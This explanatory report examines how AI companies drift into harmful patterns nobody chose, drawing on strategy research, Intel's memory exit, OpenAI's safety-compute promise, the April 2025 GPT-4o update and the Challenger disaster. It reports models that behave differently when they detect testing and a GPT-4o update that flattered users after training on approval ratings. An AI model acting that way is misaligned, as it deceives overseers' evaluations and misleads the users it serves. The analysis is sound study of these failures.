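# How organizations building AI can follow harmful strategies that no one chose

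## What it means for an organization to act without intending the result

An organization can follow a consistent course for years without any of its members having chosen it. Management researchers call this an emergent strategy, as opposed to a deliberate strategy, which leaders intend and then carry out. The distinction matters for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because their everyday choices about schedules, staff and tests determine how much anyone knows about a powerful product before it reaches the public. When such a company causes harm, executives may have known of the danger and gone ahead, or many people may each have made a small, defensible choice without seeing where the choices were leading.

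Suppose a company releases a new AI model every six months. Its staff spend twelve weeks testing the first model for dangerous abilities. The second takes only ten because new software automates two weeks of manual work. The third closely resembles the second, so the testers reuse some old results and finish in nine. Before the fourth release, a computer outage takes up two weeks, and the testers make do with seven because customers have already signed contracts for the launch date. The fourth model causes no trouble, so the fifth model's manager cuts another week. A different manager approves each schedule, compares it only with the one before, and gives a reason that most outside experts would accept. In two years the testing time has halved, though nobody proposed halving it. A month after the fifth release, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network.

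### What a frontier AI company does

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it reproduces patterns in an enormous body of data. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the company has to discover them by testing the model, which is called evaluation. Testers might ask for help in making a pathogen, or give the model a practice network to attack. The company then releases the model to customers through an app, through a connection to their own software, or as a download that it cannot take back.

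The number of weeks a company spends testing a model is a crude measure of what the company learns. Better tools can do more in less time. But some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a scientific review by more than 100 experts. A week of testing such a model may reveal less than a week of testing once did.

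Most of these companies also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which cover dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A later edition of the paper lists twelve companies with a published policy. The companies write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's.

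### Patterns and plans

In everyday speech a strategy is a plan, so the invented company would have had no strategy of cutting its tests. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, objected in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) that this usage encourages people to look back at what an organization did and assume that someone had planned it. He instead defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", so that a researcher could first establish what the organization had consistently done and only then ask whether anyone had meant it. In *Tracking Strategies* he later wrote of a stream of actions. "Actions" suits this report better than "decisions" because people can act consistently without anyone having decided that they should. The book's studies follow businesses, government bodies and a university, usually over three or four decades.

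Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, contrast deliberate strategies with emergent ones. An intended strategy is what leaders plan. The part the organization carries out is deliberate, and the part it doesn't carry out is unrealized. An emergent strategy is a consistent pattern that nobody intended beforehand, or that arose despite other intentions. Suppose the invented company's board planned a release every six months, and its safety framework promised more thorough testing as the models grew more capable. Both strategies were intended, but the company carried out only the release schedule, which made that strategy deliberate. The promise of more thorough testing went unrealized, and the shrinking of the tests was an emergent strategy.

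Mintzberg and Waters treat deliberate and emergent strategy as two ends of a continuum, and most of the eight types they describe fall in between. Under an "umbrella strategy", leaders set boundaries and leave the people below them to decide what to do within those limits. The invented company fits this description fairly well. Its board never discussed the length of the tests, but it set the launch dates that the tests had to fit. Calling the result emergent describes the testing accurately but omits the board's choice of launch dates.

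A strategy that no one chose need not be harmful. Mintzberg (2016), in *Need a strategy?*, compares strategies to weeds. In his example, an engineer meets a customer and builds something new, other engineers copy it, and the sales staff take it up. The company then has a new line of business that may surprise managers at head office. Managers who notice the pattern can encourage it or stop it. Mintzberg adds that it is sometimes better "to pretend not to notice" until the pattern has shown its worth. That may be good advice about a promising product, but a manager who pretends not to notice a decline in testing knows that it is happening.

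### Four grades of intent

The word "emergent" therefore does not settle what anybody knew. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but they come as no surprise, and the doctor has weighed them against the benefit. Leaders can stand in the same relation to a pattern in their own organization. Four grades of intent keep the possibilities apart:

- Someone aimed at the outcome.
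- Someone foresaw the outcome and accepted it for the sake of something else.
- People chose each step, but nobody added the steps up.
- Nobody could have foreseen the outcome with the knowledge available at the time.

A grade of intent always applies to a particular outcome. An executive might have intended to shorten testing without ever imagining the attack on the hospital. The grade also applies to particular people, since a tester may have worked out what the steps would lead to when the chief executive had not.

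Criminal law has similar grades. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, treats a person's state of mind separately for each element of an offense. A person acts purposely when the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain". Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice such a risk when one should have, where the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. These categories match the four grades only loosely. Someone who foresees and accepts an outcome may be acting knowingly or only recklessly. For harm from an AI model, recklessness is more likely, because hardly anyone who approves a release is practically certain that a disaster will follow. If nobody added up the steps, the people involved were negligent only if a reasonable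 person in their position would have done so.

If someone at the invented company intended to shorten testing, its files should contain a plan that predates the cuts, perhaps a memo in which the chief executive asks for testing to be cut to six weeks within two years. Such a memo would still not show that anyone intended the break-in, which no ordinary business would want.

When people knowingly accept a risk, they tend to leave a record of warnings and replies. The head of testing might have sent the executives all five figures in one table, with a note that the longest exercise, a simulated attack on a large network, no longer fit into the schedule. An executive might have replied that the launch date would not change. That exchange, or sworn testimony about a meeting where they discussed the same thing, would show that someone saw the risk and let the release go ahead.

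If nobody added up the steps, investigators will find five separately signed approvals, each comparing one release with the last, and no document that lists all five numbers. The managers will say that the total surprises them. This grade is the hardest to establish because the evidence is mostly an absence of records, which could also mean that people raised worries aloud, deleted messages, or avoided writing things down. Investigators can check where the total should have appeared, such as the test team's yearly budget, and ask who read those records.

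Anyone with the figures could have calculated the halving in advance. The break-in may have been unforeseeable, which the investigators can test by putting the fifth model through the original twelve-week program. If the old tests expose the dangerous ability, the company gave up a warning when it cut the program. If the model passes, the lost six weeks probably made no difference, and the remaining question is whether any specialist at the time knew of a test that would have caught the problem.

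Real records rarely show so clearly whether an organization intended a result. The Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, became public in 1971, and well-informed people drew opposite conclusions about how the country had got into the war. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. had described a series of steps that leaders reasonably believed, each time, would be the last one necessary. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, argued that presidents understood the risks when they deepened US involvement. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the task force that produced the papers, disagreed with both in *The New York Review of Books* that December. In Gelb's account, presidents took the smallest step that they thought would stave off defeat, knowing that it would not win the war and that they would probably have to do more later.

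Gelb's best evidence concerns the options that presidents refused. In 1964 and 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Johnson that they could promise success in the air war only if he let them bomb every target in the first eight weeks. Johnson spread the targets over four years. Advisers attached promises of victory almost exclusively to the largest proposals, so a president who kept choosing smaller ones had little reason to expect victory. The same method would work on the invented company, where a rejected proposal to delay the launch and keep the full twelve weeks would be better evidence of what executives knew than their later recollections. But the method has limits. Gelb conceded that there had been "optimism in plenty" and that very few people had pictured what the war would look like by 1968, so the presidents were somewhere between accepting the outcome and failing to see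 where their decisions would lead.

### Choices without a chosen outcome

An outcome that no one chose can still result from choices people made. The invented company's managers made five choices about testing, and its board made another about launch dates. The economist Alfred Kahn gave the classic account of how choices can add up to something that the people making them would have rejected. His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people took a car, bus or plane whenever they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, which dismayed people who had not been riding it. Kahn argued that a hundred consumers who each choose an option would not necessarily have voted for the combined result, a problem he called the tyranny of small decisions.

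The comparison makes companies look a little better than they should, because no traveler in Ithaca had the job of adding up everyone's journeys, while a company has people whose job includes adding up its separate decisions and can appoint more of them. When nobody in a company has done this, it is fair to ask whether they lacked the figures or the time, or preferred not to know. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns, and the phrase makes it easy to skip this question.

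Preferring not to know is a choice. Suppose an analyst at the invented company offers to chart testing time across all five releases, and an executive who suspects what the chart would show says not to bother. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person believes otherwise. By that standard the executive knew that testing had shrunk and accepted the outcome. If nobody had thought of making a chart, the outcome would still be the result of steps that nobody added up. The *Model Penal Code* also counts a failure to act as conduct, though it attaches liability to a failure alone only where the law imposes a duty to act. Declining an analyst's offer or deleting an agenda item can therefore matter as much as signing an approval.

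### What outsiders can see

Almost all the evidence that would distinguish the four grades is inside the company. Frontier AI companies publish their frameworks and some of their test results, but outsiders do not normally see the draft schedules, the rejected proposals or the messages between testers and executives. Even directors may see too little. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*). Altman returned within days. The public learns about internal decisions mainly when former employees speak out, journalists find sources, or a lawsuit forces the release of documents.

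In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported something close to the invented case. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relates that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate the newer o3. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). These sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. If they were right, someone at OpenAI probably accepted shorter testing in order to release models sooner. The testing time may also have shrunk over several releases, with each manager comparing only the last two. The approvals for the models between GPT-4 and o3 would help show which happened, as would any message in which someone at the company compared the six months with the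 few days.

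## How budgets and measured targets add up to a strategy

Budgets are often a better place than test schedules to look for a strategy that nobody chose, because a company has to write down how it divides money, staff and machines among competing projects. Each time managers allocate resources, they move the company toward or away from its announced strategy, according to the consultancy Innosight's summary of an article by Joseph Bower and Clark Gilbert. Over several years, the allocations form a pattern that may not match anybody's plan.

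### How a proposal gets its money

Bower, a professor at Harvard Business School, began this line of research with *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), a study of how a large company decided on its investments. The usual picture was that executives chose a strategy and then paid for the projects that served it. Bower found that much of the choosing happened further down. Robert Burgelman of Stanford later extended the account, and the combined version has four steps:

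1. Engineers, scientists or sales staff see a problem or an opportunity and propose a project. They describe it in technical detail that executives are seldom able to check.
2. Middle managers back some proposals and let others die. Backing a failure damages a manager's reputation, so managers favor projects that will look good on whatever measures the company uses to judge them.
3. The company ranks the surviving proposals by a rule, such as expected profit per dollar invested, and funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out.
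4. Executives approve most of what reaches them. Once enough approvals have gone in one direction, they rewrite the official strategy to describe it.

Executives have a lot of influence in this account, much of it indirect. They decide who reports to whom, what counts as success and which rule to use for ranking proposals. Bower called these arrangements the structural context. An executive who changes the ranking rule can redirect hundreds of projects without looking at any of them.

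In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, Burgelman (1991) distinguishes an induced process, in which staff propose projects that fit the official strategy, from an autonomous process that runs alongside it, in which they pursue ideas outside that strategy. From a field study of the chipmaker Intel, he concluded that a successful change of direction has probably grown out of autonomous experiments before executives announce it. He also proposed that executives at consistently successful companies work on these processes as well as on the content of the strategy.

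The rewriting in the last step can mislead anyone who later reads the company's documents, because they now contain a plan for a pattern that arose without one. Mintzberg recommends that managers who recognize a valuable emergent strategy make it deliberate from then on. Executives who find a harmful pattern in the budget and write it into next year's plan have likewise accepted it, even if nobody chose it in earlier years.

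### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel was the first company to succeed with dynamic random access memory, or DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. By the end of the 1970s it had about a dozen competitors, according to Commoncog, which quotes the memoir of Andy Grove, then one of Intel's top executives. Rivals were often first to get a new generation of chips right, but Grove wrote that "Intel still stood for memories."

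Chip factories work on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a factory can start only so many wafers in a month. Intel's planners allocated this capacity first to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer, a rule Burgelman traced in his field study. The rule sounds like routine good management, and executives had no reason to think of it as a decision about what business Intel was in.

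An example with invented numbers shows how a rule for allocating production can become a strategy. A factory starts 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer of memory chips earns $300 more than it costs to make, and each wafer of microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, earns $900 more. The planners therefore meet the demand for microprocessors first and use the remaining wafers for memory. At first customers want only 2,000 wafers of microprocessors a month, which leaves 8,000 for memory. A year later they want 5,000, and the year after that 9,000, so memory falls to 5,000 wafers and then to 1,000. The planners applied the same rule each year, and no one asked them whether the company should give up memory.

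*Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), a teaching case by Burgelman, is set at the end of 1984, when Intel's executives were still deciding whether to stay in the memory business. According to Innosight, Grove asked his colleague Gordon Moore what they would do if they had just acquired Intel. Moore said they should get out of memory, and they agreed to do it. By then memory brought in only 4% of sales. Lower-level managers had already moved away from memory, but it still received a third of the research budget.

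The gap between 4% and a third arose because the margin rule applied to the factories but not to research, where executives kept paying for the product they thought defined the company. Intel therefore had two strategies for memory at once, an emergent one in its factories and an official one in its laboratories. The executives' decision in effect brought the research budget into line with the factories.

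Intel is good evidence that a company can leave a business before its leaders decide to, but weaker evidence that nobody could see it happening. Sales by product are among the first figures an executive reads, and memory's share must have been falling for years. Somebody had also chosen the margin rule, and it worked as such rules are meant to. The case may be popular in business schools because it ended well, with Intel going on to dominate the market for microprocessors.

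The same process would apply to any activity that ranks low. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities earns no margin, and its main benefit is preventing accidents. If a company makes its safety work compete with its products under the same rule, the safety work will tend to lose whenever capacity is short, even if the people applying the rule have no view about safety.

### Habit and accident

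Two other accounts of how organizations choose compete with Bower's and Burgelman's. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials cannot compare every option against every value they hold. They compare a few options that differ slightly from what they are doing now, pick one, and correct it later if somebody complains. This account, called incrementalism, implies that last year's budget is the best guide to this year's.

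*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, 1972) describes organizations, including universities, that have unclear goals and whose members wander in and out of meetings. Problems, ready-made solutions and participants arrive for unrelated reasons, like rubbish in a can, and the outcome depends on which of them are present when the meeting ends. People often make a decision without addressing the relevant problem, because it has moved to another meeting or nobody has raised it yet.

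The three accounts predict different things about a safety team that asks for more computers every quarter. If the organization follows a ranking rule, the team will lose whenever capacity is short, and its allocation may fall steeply in a single quarter when a more profitable use comes along. Under incrementalism, a steep fall would be surprising, since each allocation starts from the one before. Under the garbage can model, the decisions should show no consistent direction. The team might win in March and lose in June because a sympathetic executive attended only the first meeting. Two or three years of quarterly figures would be strong evidence of which account fits. An emergent strategy is by definition consistent, so the garbage can model seems best suited to explaining single odd decisions.

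### A share that shrinks without a vote

Computing power, or compute, is one of a frontier AI company's scarcest resources. Training models, testing them, serving them to customers and doing research on them all use the same stock of specialized chips. In a hypothetical example, a company starts with 100 units of compute and gives its safety team 20. Each year, total compute triples and the safety team's allocation grows by half.

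| | Total compute | Safety team | Safety team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| After 1 year | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| After 2 years | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| After 3 years | 2,700 | 67.5 | 2.5% |

The team's share halves every year because its allocation grows by a factor of 1.5 while the total triples. To keep its original 20%, the team would need 540 units by the third year, eight times what it has. Nobody has voted to cut anything, and every year the head of safety asks for more and gets an increase of 50%. Lindblom's kind of budgeting has this effect in a company that is growing very fast, because everyone compares the team's allocation with last year's rather than with other teams' allocations this year, which would show the decline.

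A falling share does not prove neglect, because the team has more than three times the compute it started with and much safety research needs only small models. The share matters for work that needs more compute as the newest model gets larger, such as running long tests on it, or training a copy of it to misbehave and checking whether the company's methods detect the misbehavior. A team that must do this work on each new model will fall behind if its compute grows only 50% a year.

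### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made a public promise that might have prevented this. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem OpenAI hoped to solve within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

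The words "to date" limit the promise to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's capacity then grew as in the example above. If the company kept its promise by setting aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year, that would be 20 units out of 2,700 in the third year, or about 0.7%. Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever have.

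Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune*, reported that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn's sources were half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity, known as flex compute, between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

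One of these sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said that the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources told Kahn that the problem worsened after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with the standing to win arguments over compute. This closely fits Bower's account, in which a proposal depends on the backing of a manager with a strong reputation. Another source said that the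 shortage had plagued the team from the start, which would make Sutskever's absence a smaller part of the explanation. Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, told a US Senate committee that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He testified under his own name, but he is on the same side of the dispute.

OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. In the summer of 2024, five senators asked the company, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research or, failing that, what percentage it was dedicating. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. The next day, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the commitment was to "safety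 efforts across the entire company". In restating the promise, the company did not say how much compute it had dedicated so far.

Altman was partly right about the original wording. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem, superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Counting all safety work toward the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring could count as a safety effort across the company, but it isn't research into how to control a superintelligence.

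If Kahn's sources are right, the team ran short of compute mostly because executives refused its requests, rather than through gradual drift over a series of comfortable annual increases. The team asked for more, and identifiable executives repeatedly said no, even though they could compare its share with the public figure of 20%. They must have known that the team was going short, and accepted that so the chips could be used for something else.

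Breaking the promise is a separate outcome, and the evidence is less clear on whether anyone chose it. Because no one had defined the 20%, an executive could refuse a request for compute one quarter and assume that later quarters would make up the difference. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver most of the compute near the end of that period. An executive who reasoned this way could have broken the promise without deciding to, while one who left the figure vague to have room to refuse was acting deliberately. The quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024, and the messages sent with the refusals, would help distinguish the two.

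Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks, had fallen from about 30 to 16. He said this had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people had left one at a time. If he was right, OpenAI lost safety staff through separate resignations in the same year that it reduced compute for safety work by refusing requests. The two losses are connected, since Leike gave the struggle for compute as one of his complaints when he left.

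### When a measure becomes a target

Ranking projects by a rule requires a measure, and that measure can replace the purpose it was meant to serve. The sociologist Robert Merton described one form of this in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organizations train officials to follow rules because the rules usually serve a purpose. Officials whose careers depend on following the rules come to treat them as the purpose, and may turn away someone the rules were meant to help over a paperwork error. Merton called this the displacement of goals. It can happen without bad faith, and conscientious people may be the most prone to it.

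The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to steer economies by controlling the money supply. Statistical relationships that had held for years tended to break down once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

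The testing team at the invented company can illustrate the difference between Goodhart's problem and Merton's. For Goodhart's, suppose executives notice that careful teams run many tests before a launch, and start to pay bonuses for the number of tests completed. Until then the number was a fair guide to thoroughness, because testers chose each test on its merits. Now they can raise the number by splitting an old test into three, which is quicker than designing a new one. The simulated attack on a large network takes two weeks and counts as one test, so people stop volunteering for it. After a year the number has doubled and the testing is worse. Merton's problem would arise even without a bonus, if the testers worked faithfully through an approved list that left out a dangerous ability of the new model.

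Targets affect the training of an AI model much more directly than bonuses affect employees, since bonuses take time to change what people do and some people ignore them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Any gap between the score and what the company wants will tend to widen as training goes on, because the adjustments depend only on the score.

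### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI met this problem in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week after the launch, OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is the source of most of what outsiders know about the episode.

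OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal, a score used in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic. Memory made the effect worse in some cases.

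The company then reviewed the combined model. Its automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model so that the company can compare their behavior with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which people at OpenAI call a vibe check. Some of these testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers elsewhere in the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

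OpenAI had good numbers, but some of its experts were uneasy. The company writes that it "decided to launch" because of the positive signals from users, and it calls this "the wrong call". It does not say whether a product manager made the decision alone, whether the chief executive approved it, or whether the testers had a chance to object.

The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

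The company used users' approval as a reward in training, then checked the result by measuring users' approval again, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on that check, and better averages would not have fixed this flaw. Only the expert testers in the review drew on a different kind of evidence, and the company gave them less weight because their evidence was not a number.

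Of the four grades of intent, the episode best fits the one in which people choose each step and nobody adds the steps up. Staff tested the combined changes, but not for the sycophancy that had accumulated. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted a flatterer, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The result was still foreseeable, because staff had already been discussing the risk. The decision to launch comes closer to knowing acceptance, because somebody overrode the testers' doubts, but those doubts amounted to a vague sense that something was off. If a tester had written "this model will tell users whatever they want to hear" and the launch had gone ahead anyway, it would count as knowing acceptance.

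All of this comes from OpenAI's own description, and a company in its position would rather say that it missed a problem than that it saw one and shipped anyway. But the description includes details that count against OpenAI, such as the testers' doubts and the missing test, which a purely self-serving account would probably have left out. Notes from the launch discussion would be better evidence.

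OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, try some updates first on volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The most important change was to the rule for approving a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for problems like deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rule, problems of behavior, including deception and personality, could also block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and even if the A/B tests looked good. With that rule in place, the people who thought the April model felt slightly off could have stopped its launch.

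## How unsafe practice comes to look normal

Unlike the testers who thought ChatGPT felt slightly off in April 2025, engineers on the US space shuttle had years of measurements to support their concerns. The engineers found, recorded and analyzed damage to a critical seal, and over four years they came to treat it as an acceptable feature of the design. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

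The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She had at first suspected them of being amoral calculators, who knowingly accept a danger because they expect the gain to outweigh the harm. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal after it repeatedly causes no disaster.

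### Four years of damaged seals

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint in the right-hand booster, one of two solid-fuel rockets that lifted the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters from steel segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas inside. Putty shielded the rings from the heat, and the second ring was a backup for the first.

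Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission, whose history of the joint is the source for the events that follow. But some engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", while Thiokol's engineers thought the movement would do little harm. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had built up, and they reclassified the joint as one without a reliable backup. NASA required backups, so headquarters waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983. Many managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

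Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated once the shuttle was flying. Inspectors saw something unexpected in the recovered boosters, engineers formally acknowledged a possible danger and analyzed it, reviewers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

The first damage occurred on the second flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion found in a joint between segments before the accident. Thiokol suspected that the gas had shot through small holes in the putty, and later switched putties. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the third flight.

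On the tenth flight, in February 1984, rings eroded in two places, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held at about three times the pressure inside a firing booster. Reviewers therefore recommended the next launch while "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement". The engineers now expected some erosion, which had previously been a departure from the design, and had a limit for how much they would tolerate, with a margin of about 5%.

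Meanwhile, the engineers had been raising the air pressure they used to check the rings for leaks after assembly, because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and the holes let in jets of gas. Joints between segments were damaged on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the full increase. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that he had known the check could cause erosion and had been concerned about it. The trade was defensible, since an undetected leak could be worse than a scorched ring, but it also made scorched rings a routine sight.

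The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F. Gas got past a first ring before it had sealed and left black soot behind the ring, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable."

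Three months later, on the seventeenth flight, the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum, and the second ring eroded too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the leak check on that nozzle had missed a bad seal because the pressure was too low, and that a check at higher pressure would catch one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why anyone should still trust the calculation for the other joints after it had failed for the nozzle.

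The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than the weather on any earlier shuttle launch. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against launching. To check whether temperature mattered, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so the managers saw no pattern. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had included the undamaged flights, which would have revealed one. Joints between booster segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The joint that failed was at about 31°F at launch.

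### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan calls one of the three parts of her account the production of culture, meaning that the group working on the boosters built up a shared understanding of what counted as a problem. Every flight that came back gave the group a precedent. Mulloy told the commission that addressing a launch constraint meant asking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Every damaged ring added to that base, so the group could accept more damage on later flights. The managers in the hypothetical AI company did something similar when each compared a test schedule only with the one before.

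Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean the beliefs the group shared with NASA and the rest of the aerospace industry. Engineers expect a new machine to surprise them, and they know no review can remove every risk. They accept budgets and deadlines as legitimate limits, and they expect anyone who disagrees to bring data. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheaper, after deciding the technical criticisms of its proposal were easy to correct. To people with these beliefs, flying with a known flaw looked like ordinary engineering. The same beliefs put Thiokol's engineers at a disadvantage the evening before the launch, when they had good reason to worry about the cold but few measurements.

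The last part of the explanation is structural secrecy, in which division of labor and reporting lines keep people from seeing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. The top-level review received only a one-page chart on the subject, which did not mention temperature. Senior officials apparently never learned of the launch constraint. Time had a similar effect, because the group saw the damage one flight at a time, often with a flight without damage in between.

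Structural secrecy explains less about the final five months. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall showed NASA headquarters the whole history of erosion, and the commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing also recommended that the shuttle keep flying, and headquarters may have paid most attention to that recommendation.

### How the rules carried the process

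A NASA waiver was itself a procedure, with written reasons and signatures, though Vaughan at first read the waivers as permission to ignore rules. The rules required staff to list the critical parts, justify keeping each one, and discuss any damage before the next flight, and they mostly did. In doing so, they turned a doubt about the joint into a signed reason to fly, and the next reviewers started from that reason. An auditor who checked only whether the paperwork was complete would have found little wrong with most of it.

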